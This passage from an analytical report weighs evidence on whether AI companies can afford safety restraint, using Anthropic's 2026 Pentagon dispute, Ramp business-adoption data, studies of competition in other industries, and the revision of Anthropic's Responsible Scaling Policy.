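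A better test would be to ask researchers with similar offers from several companies, before they start work, why they chose the one they did, and to compare their answers. Another would be to check whether more staff left Anthropic after February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause.

The July 2026 staff statement shows that many employees support a joint effort, but not that they would take a lower salary or leave a leading company to work for a company that slowed down alone.

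### Why people's choices differ from their answers

Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 US adults in June 2026, found that AI use had risen significantly in a year while trust remained low. About half of US adults now use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center (2026), but in February 2026 only 8% told Pew they had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

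People can reasonably keep using AI despite this distrust, because someone who distrusts every AI company equally has no safer supplier to switch to. General distrust therefore does little to help a company that competes on safety unless customers believe it is safer than the others.

People may also overstate what they would pay, since a hypothetical choice costs them nothing. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work by List and Gallet to support the view that stated and actual preferences differ systematically, while *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) cites Murphy and colleagues for the view that hypothetical and real payments are usually not very different. Even if users in Zou's experiment overstated every value by a factor of two, they would still value the promise of no human readers most, at $5.60 a month.

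Ignorance probably explains part of the gap too. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's maker trained its model on what they typed. Zou also counted how many of five privacy tools, such as temporary chats and deleted histories, each person had used. Knowing the training policy was associated with using 0.34 more tools, twice the increase associated with one more point of concern on a five-point scale. But people who care enough to use these tools may also be more likely to look up the policy, so telling everyone about it might have a smaller effect.

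*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people asked for truthfulness more than any other quality, yet sometimes picked answers that contained more errors. Because users cannot reward accuracy they fail to notice, a company that spent heavily on it could lose those comparisons to a rival whose mistakes sounded convincing.

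## Market data and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused two military uses of its AI and lost the US Defense Department as a customer. By April more businesses in the best-known set of payment data were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. Anthropic was already growing quickly before the dispute and had other advantages, so its lead doesn't establish that customers rewarded the refusal.

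### Two refused uses and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic allowed the military some uses it forbade other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

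In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official complained that Anthropic's two limits left a large grey area and that the department could not negotiate over individual uses.

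Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

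The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon announced the formal designation on 5 March, a step that Toropin (2026) called unprecedented.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic losing its contract. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the department accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor that had just won his company's customer. xAI, the maker of Grok, also supplies the department, and it probably accepted the "any lawful use" wording because Hegseth's January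 order covered every AI contract. If OpenAI accepted that wording too, its red lines may add little to what the law already forbids.

### Where the designation stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

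On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling still keeps Claude out of the department's systems, including those that contractors operate. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

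The two courts disagreed about why the department penalised Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals ruling, which held that the department excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of its views on regulation. On this account, the restraint itself led to the penalty. Judge Lin thought Anthropic's contracting position alone would not have led to these measures. She pointed out that Anthropic had worked under the same two limits for two years while the department praised it and gave it a top-secret clearance. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official was still negotiating with Amodei by email and wrote that "we are very close here".

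If Lin is right, a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. Whether or not he is right, the heaviest pressure on Anthropic came from a government. An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms buys from someone else, but the Pentagon also told its contractors to stop buying from Anthropic. This penalty is poor evidence for "race or fail", which is a claim about competitors.

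### Whether the military found a replacement

Hegseth told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". Many companies were willing to sell to it, but their models were not already in place. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Claude was part of Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that helps the military select and rank targets. According to McNamee, US forces kept using it in their campaign in Iran after the blacklisting.

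In mid-March the department's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). According to Scientific American, staff have to remove each connection to Claude separately, and a new model must pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system.

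Officials had 180 days from early March to remove Claude. On 10 September, about a week after the deadline, Michael said that roughly 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule, the full replacement would take about seven months, but the military could use Claude in the meantime, so it was never without a frontier model.

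It is unclear whether the replacements are as good as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed those systems, which did not allow AI agents, rather than the models that had replaced Claude.

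For most of what the military used Claude for, then, the replacement argument held, after a delay. For the two uses Anthropic had refused, the outcome depends on the new contracts:

- If xAI's contract allows any lawful use, the military may now do things with Grok that it could not do with Claude without breaking the contract. Anthropic's refusal would then have delayed those uses by a few months at most.
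- If the department honours OpenAI's red lines and applies similar ones to its other suppliers, the limits have survived even though Anthropic has gone. Anthropic's refusal may even have helped OpenAI to obtain them, since the department had just shown how hard it was to replace a supplier.

The department may also have had no immediate plans for either use. Officials mainly objected to a supplier having any say in military decisions.

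The dispute could make the next refusal less effective, because the Pentagon now deliberately buys from several companies and could drop any one of them faster than it dropped Anthropic. The next refusal could also be riskier for the company. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement must accept the department's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

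Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the Pentagon could still replace Anthropic because other companies were willing to sell. A law against the two uses would bind the military whichever model it bought.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The lost agreement was worth an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic was more worried about its other customers. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

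By September, Defense News was reporting Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in business. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was trying to prove harm in court. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation and described the financial risk to Anthropic as "relatively contained".

Lin suspended the widest measures after four weeks, so Anthropic's later growth cannot show that it would have prospered if every military contractor had been forced to leave.

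Parts of the government also wanted Anthropic back. By April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. White House officials were discussing further cooperation with Amodei that month. A company whose model is hard to match can refuse a powerful customer and still keep some of its business. That is awkward for advocates of pacing, because a company gets such a model by doing frontier research quickly. Anthropic's fast research may have made it easier for the company to limit what it sells.

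### Downloads and calls to delete ChatGPT

On Saturday 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the US. Axios also reports that an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers and a Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes.

None of these figures measures how many people left ChatGPT. People can upvote a post without leaving, and a download ranking counts new downloads, not existing users. ChatGPT had far more existing users than Claude and was still second in the chart. About three months later, Zou's survey still found ChatGPT far ahead of Claude as people's main assistant, though Claude's share may have been even smaller before the dispute.

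### What Ramp measures

Business customers are a better test of whether AI companies can afford restraint, because they usually bring in more revenue. The most detailed public data series on them is the AI Index from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company. It covers more than 85,000 US businesses. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). An AI company's adoption share is the percentage of these businesses that pay that company.

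The Decoder points out that adoption share doesn't measure how much each business spends. A firm with one cheap subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. A business can also pay several AI companies, so one company's share can rise without another's falling.

Ramp's sample leaves out consumers, government departments, nearly all foreign companies, and US businesses that don't pay through Ramp. The contract Anthropic lost would therefore not appear in it. OpenAI objected in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* that its large corporate deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp does include invoices, but only those that its customers pay through its system. If OpenAI does better among very large companies, Ramp's figures understate its position.

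The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the index as showing that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. That claim is too broad, because Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses. Survey results are also hard to compare with Ramp's. Benaich cites the index alongside a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly. But more than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and an organisation can use AI without paying for it.

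A larger problem for judging commercial success is that a few customers provide most of the money. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Kharazian is Ramp's lead economist and says he owns no stock in any AI company. By his figures, one large customer is worth about as much as 400 of the others on average. An AI company could gain hundreds of small customers who admire its caution, lose one large customer that dislikes it, and earn no more revenue, even though its adoption share had risen.

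### Adoption before and after the dispute

The table combines several of Ramp's monthly updates. The figures for March, May and September are calculated from the changes Ramp reported for the following month.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | under 8% | about 32% | about −24 |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% | −4.6 |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
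| May 2026 | 41.0% | 39.6% | 1.4 |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| September 2026 | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

Both companies' shares jumped by about seven points between April and May. It is unlikely that both gained that many customers in one month, since Anthropic had gained 3.8 points the month before and OpenAI had lost 2.9. A change in Ramp's sample or method could produce such a jump, so it is safer to compare the gap between the companies across those months than their shares. By that measure, OpenAI's recovery was small and brief. It cut Anthropic's lead from 2.1 points to 1.4 in May, but the lead had doubled by June. Each company then gained about one point over the summer.

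Anthropic's share rose by more than 22 points between April 2025 and March 2026, or over two points a month. Most of that period came before the Pentagon dispute. By February, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic was already winning about 70% of head-to-head contests for business customers. Ramp's last update before the dispute was Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Between June and October, after the dispute had made Anthropic's caution famous, its share rose by only 0.6 points a month.

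OpenAI's share fell in April, the same month as Anthropic's large gain. If many businesses had left in protest, the share should have fallen in March, the first full month after OpenAI took the Pentagon deal, but it was slightly above the 34.8% that Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reports for November 2025. The April fall could be a delayed response, since businesses may need time to cancel a contract and move their work. It could equally reflect a better product or a sales campaign, and monthly totals cannot separate these explanations.

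Spending has since moved in both directions. In October, spending on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in November, AI spending on OpenAI fell 6.2% while spending on Anthropic rose 5.5%. Swings of this size are common, so a good month after a principled refusal is weak evidence that the refusal caused it.

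### Most of Anthropic's customers also pay OpenAI

In early 2026, 16% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid both companies, twice the share a year earlier. Kharazian suggested this could be because different teams prefer different models or because businesses are trying a second supplier before settling on one. In the second case, the share paying both should eventually fall.

Instead, it has grown. In October, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, a total of 85.4%. But only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is almost two thirds of Anthropic's customers.

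Most businesses that pay Anthropic therefore also pay OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms. They may prefer Anthropic's conduct, but it has not led them to stop buying from OpenAI. The overlap also weakens the idea that the loser of an AI race is left with nothing. OpenAI lost first place and still sells to two in five businesses in the data. In Gan's model, what a company gives up through restraint depends heavily on how much the loser keeps, and OpenAI kept a lot of business customers in 2026. However, OpenAI was still selling frontier models, and a company that stopped developing them might lose customers much faster.

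### Other reasons why Anthropic grew

Anthropic's coding tools are a more direct explanation. VentureBeat reports that Claude first became popular with engineers, who then helped it spread through their companies. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. The top 1% of businesses by spending are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. These companies may care about safety, but they also have an obvious reason to choose the best coding assistant.

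The average price per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 by late summer, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Lower prices may have helped AI spread to more businesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI both cut their prices, so the drop does little to explain why Anthropic gained on OpenAI. Anthropic overtook OpenAI soon after the price peak, which suggests that it did not overtake it by charging less. But the average also depends on which models customers choose, and it rises when they move to more expensive ones.

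An AI company can grow quickly without a reputation for restraint, as SpaceXAI (xAI's current name in Ramp's data) has. Its adoption share rose by 2.2 points in October to 6.3%, while Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points. Kharazian credits a strong coding product, a popular consumer agent and a large supply of computing power, and compares the company's path with Anthropic's. Restraint may still have helped Anthropic, because customers may have different reasons for choosing different companies.

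Comparing adoption shares with companies' independent safety grades would not settle the matter either. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI can be ranked in six ways, so grades unrelated to sales would match the order of adoption one time in six by chance. With five companies the chance falls to one in 120, but a perfect match could still have other explanations. The companies with the best grades might also have the best coding tools. Sales could also improve grades, because a company with more revenue can hire more safety researchers.

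Ramp's published totals combine all businesses, so a better test would look at individual ones. If the refusal won customers, businesses that heard about it should have switched to Anthropic more often than similar businesses that hadn't, and new customers should mention it when an independent researcher asks why they switched. Ideally, the test would also separate businesses with military contracts, which had a reason to leave, from those without.

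### Refusing a customer and slowing research

Anthropic refused two uses of models it had already built, but it kept training better ones. The spending data suggest that stopping would have been much more expensive than refusing those uses. In October, the most advanced model lines from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of the spending Ramp tracked. Businesses also move to more expensive models as they gain experience. According to Kharazian, models priced above $15 per million output tokens make up 25% of a business's spending after its first month of spending $100 on AI, and 64% by the 21st month.

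A company that let its best model fall behind would risk much of that revenue, starting with the large customers that matter most. Growth in customer service spending may be easing this pressure. Customer service departments accounted for 13.3% of assigned spending in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects them to rely on cheaper and faster models. A company could serve these customers well without having the most capable model, but its profit margins would be thinner, partly because open models limit what it can charge. Open models take only about 1% of business spending, but Kharazian compares them to budget airlines, whose effect on fares is much larger than their share of passengers.

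In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic turned down a prominent customer, suffered a penalty that few other buyers could impose, and kept growing. "Race or fail" was therefore wrong for this kind of restraint and a company in this position. It is harder to tell whether the refusal helped Anthropic grow, because we would need to know how it would have done if it had agreed. It might have won fewer cautious customers, or kept its defence business and grown even faster.

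## What studies of other industries found

When New York garages, credit rating agencies and biologists faced more competition, the quality of their work tended to fall. However, flying did not become more dangerous after US airlines began competing freely on fares and routes, though a federal agency still regulated their safety.

How much of this applies to AI depends on four features of each industry:

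| Industry | Who suffers if quality is poor | Can buyers see quality? | What being first is worth | Regulators and insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions tests | Everyone who breathes the air | Yes, but they want a pass, accurate or not | Little | State audits |
| Credit ratings | Investors, who use the ratings free | Only after years, when borrowers default | Little | Regulators rely on the ratings |
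| Protein research | Later researchers and drug developers | Yes, through standard scores | More citations and better journals | Little role |
| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Partly, from accident records | Little | A federal safety regulator, and insurers |
| Car seat belts in 1956 | Mostly the people in the car | They could see the belt, but many doubted it helped | Little | No consistent standards |
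| Frontier AI | Users for everyday faults, anyone for misuse or catastrophe | Everyday faults yes, rare dangers no | Disputed | Laws in a few places, partly on publishing safety frameworks |

### Garages that let dirty cars pass

New York State leaves most vehicle emissions testing to private garages. The state sets the price of a test, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price. But customers want their cars to pass, and a loyal customer may spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs.

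*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 and counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, after allowing for the cars' model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars failed, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed for each extra rival. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

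The 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when they had more garages nearby. This suggests that cleaner cars in crowded areas don't explain the higher pass rates there.

The effect also appeared only where cheating was easy. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes, but the car must then be driven for a while before its self-checks are complete again. The rules let cars built from 1996 to 2000 pass with two unfinished checks, but allowed only one in newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

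Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, so strict garages lost business, the kind of loss "race or fail" predicts. But having one more rival explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older test, which was easier to fake, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Audits did not stop the cheating. New York carried out nearly 7,000 in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

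New garages reacted about four times as strongly to each nearby rival as established garages did. But they were stricter than established garages when they had no rivals nearby, and were more lenient only when they had five or more.

Like the car tests, AI safeguards against misuse mostly protect outsiders. But nearly every driver wants to pass, while few AI customers want help with a weapon, so the pressure to be lenient should be weaker for AI companies, at least if their safeguards seldom block harmless questions. Outside evaluators whom AI companies choose and pay are a closer parallel. If evaluators compete for that work, they too have a reason to be lenient, and the results for newer cars suggest that a test that is hard to fake would help.

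### A third credit rating agency

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants it to be high, but investors, who use it for free, want it to be accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

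Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that competition from Fitch made ratings worse, although US policymakers had hoped more competition would improve them. They compared industries by how much market share Fitch gained. Where it gained more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were a poorer guide to the price of a company's bonds and its risk of default.

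In one analysis, Standard & Poor's ratings were much less informative about default risk when Fitch's share of the industry was high. Companies that Standard & Poor's considered risky were then 2.2 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe, compared with 7.7 times when Fitch's share was low.

Companies' accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that Fitch did not simply grow fastest where defaults were hard to predict. Fitch's growth also had no clear link to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Becker and Milbourn suggest that the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations once a rival was likely to take some of their future profits. Agencies could also get away with poor ratings for a long time, because defaults are rare and come late.

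The older agencies were in little danger of failing. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.3 billion in 2007. If competition did lower quality, it did so in a booming market, which suggests that companies may lower their standards under much less pressure than "race or fail" describes.

More competition may not always inflate credit ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers ratings of governments, appears to find a weaker tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

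AI users notice everyday faults much faster than investors notice an inaccurate credit rating, but rare dangers in AI can stay hidden for just as long.

### Biologists racing to publish

Research on protein structures resembles frontier AI research in some ways. Teams work in secret, often on the same problem, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective measures of how well scientists determined each structure.

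They first predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using facts scientists knew before starting work, such as whether the protein was human. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Those at the 90th percentile were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months faster, but the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

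Important proteins may also be harder to work on. To allow for this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose task is to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less to gain from being first. The quality of their structures also fell on the more promising proteins, but by less. The difference suggests competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7.

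In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival team was almost certainly doing the same work, and others read that this was very unlikely. Those with a likely rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. They may have expected to save time in other ways, or they may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found that people in most other fields also expected to hurry and check less when they had a rival.

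*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), also by Hill and Stein, finds that teams in this field who are beaten to publication get 21% fewer citations and are less likely to publish in top journals. Scientists still rush to avoid this loss, though it is far from ruinous. In Gan's model of AI companies, a company gives up little by showing restraint if the loser keeps a lot. The biologists' behaviour suggests that people may race even then.

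Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, usually by starting again with a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. An AI company can often fix a faulty product for less, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or undo an attack that someone planned with the model's help.

The mapping groups also show that scientists in the same field work more carefully when their funding depends less on being first. AI companies have no obvious source of such funding, because their investors expect a return.

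### Airlines under financial pressure

Airlines have to pay for maintenance, training and newer aircraft, so one that is short of money may be tempted to spend less on safety. Rose (1990) tested this in *Profitability and Product Quality*, using data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

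This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The link is strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest show no clear effect.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, in which accidents were most likely when profits were close to the company's target. Airlines doing much worse or much better than usual were safer. One possible reason is that managers cut safety spending when a small saving would get them to the target. If AI companies behave the same way, they may be most tempted to cut safety spending when they are just short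 of an important revenue goal, even if they are financially healthy.

US airline deregulation is a better test, because neither of these studies measures competition itself. In 1978 the government began to let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Many people feared that competition would make flying more dangerous, but Rose found no rise in accident risk. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that fatal accidents averaged 3.8 a year after deregulation, compared with 6.3 before. That drop doesn't show that competition made flying safer, because aircraft and air traffic control were improving throughout the period.

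Airlines had strong reasons to stay safe while they competed on price. The Federal Aviation Administration still set safety standards and inspected airlines. Insurers could charge a dangerous airline more, pilots could demand higher wages to fly for it, and serious accidents were hard to hide. Frontier AI companies face weaker versions of most of these pressures. The airlines' experience therefore supports combining competition with common safety rules more than it supports leaving safety to the market.

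Competition can also make companies safer more directly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. A firm loses time, money and staff when workers are injured, so a competitive firm has its own reasons to prevent injuries, just as an AI company has its own reasons to prevent leaks of its customers' data.

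### Ford, Volvo and the sale of safety

In 1956 the Ford Motor Company made safety a main selling point of its new cars. Its "Lifeguard" design offered stronger door locks, padded dashboards and a steering wheel with a recessed hub. Seat belts were a $9 option, according to The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* (1956). Ford soon dropped the campaign, and many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell".

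The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* gives the usual account that selling safety did not increase car sales. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, disputes the industry's conclusion. One in seven buyers of new Fords ordered belts, and demand far exceeded the company's expectations.

These accounts are compatible, because a feature can be popular with some customers without bringing in many new ones. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, adds that Ford neither gained nor lost sales volume against Chevrolet, its main rival, in 1956 and the following years. If so, advertising safety did Ford no obvious harm, though nobody knows how many cars it would have sold with a different campaign. *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), from the University of Illinois Archives, says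 historians still debate why Ford ended the safety campaign.

Ford had an advantage that AI companies often lack, because buyers could see and touch a seat belt in the showroom. But they could not as easily see that it worked. Many people thought it was safer to be thrown clear in a crash, or feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. Researchers at Cornell University had collected detailed reports on real crashes and found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of serious injury. Independent evidence like this could show buyers that belts worked, but it had not yet changed most people's minds.

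Ford's rival General Motors also opposed belts and tried to discourage their adoption, according to Ronan. Advertising protection against a danger is harder when a company's largest competitor plays the danger down. Doctors had at first asked carmakers to fit belts voluntarily, but by November 1955 a delegate to the American Medical Association was proposing federal safety regulation instead. Ronan thinks Ford's retreat delayed progress on car safety by almost a decade and may have helped bring about the regulation that followed.

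Volvo had more lasting success with a reputation for safety. It introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design, which spread the benefit well beyond its own customers. But its reputation alone doesn't show how many people bought Volvos for their safety, since buyers may also have wanted a durable family car.

Ford and Volvo were selling protection mainly for the people in the car, yet six out of seven Ford buyers did not order the seat belts. Safeguards that protect strangers should be even harder to sell. Neither case is much of a guide to slowing research, because a seat belt does not make a car slower or less capable.

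### Technologies that people held back from

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looks for cases in which people had a lot to gain from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) lists case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

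Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and reports that large countries and global organisations have so far resisted it.

But that value is spread across the world. A country that cooled the planet would pay the costs and take the blame while others shared the benefits, so each country has a reason to let another go first. An AI company, by contrast, hopes to keep much of the profit from its own model. Geoengineering also has no ordinary customers who could switch to a less cautious supplier.

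In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. This can produce results faster than waiting for people to catch the disease naturally, so a drug company might gain from being the first to run one. But medical researchers normally need approval from an ethics committee, and regulators decide whether to accept the results. A company that holds back is therefore largely following a rule that also applies to its competitors.

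The AI Impacts collection is also limited because it covers technologies that people resisted, so it can't show how often people gave in to similar temptations. Some of the restraint may have had other causes, such as high costs or doubts that the technology would work. And a technology that nobody has used yet may still be used later. For example, a country suffering from extreme heat could decide to use geoengineering on its own.

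The cases of geoengineering and challenge trials are evidence against the idea that people always build whatever is valuable. They are weaker evidence about whether one AI company can hold back while its rivals continue, because neither involved a few companies competing freely for the same customers.

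## Safety promises withdrawn as rivals advanced

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing mainly that rivals would carry on regardless. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also made parts of their safety rules depend on what other companies do. Competition influenced Anthropic's decision, but the people who rewrote the policy had other complaints about it.

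### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

The original Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security for a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and release.

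Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start, which the company later broadened, according to GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise therefore depended on what rivals did well before 2026, but the exception was in a footnote and many people thought the promise was binding.

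Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the exception applied | No general promise to pause |
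| ASL-3 protections | Promised | Still promised |
| Security against state-backed hackers | Promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can automate AI research | Promise to show that risks are acceptable | Goals for security and monitoring |
| Public reporting | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

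Anthropic kept its existing protections but changed the starting point for future ones. GovAI explains that under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### What Appendix A says about competitors

Appendix A of version 3.0 covers three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

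- Anthropic is clearly ahead. If it has such a model or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All its competitors are careful. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
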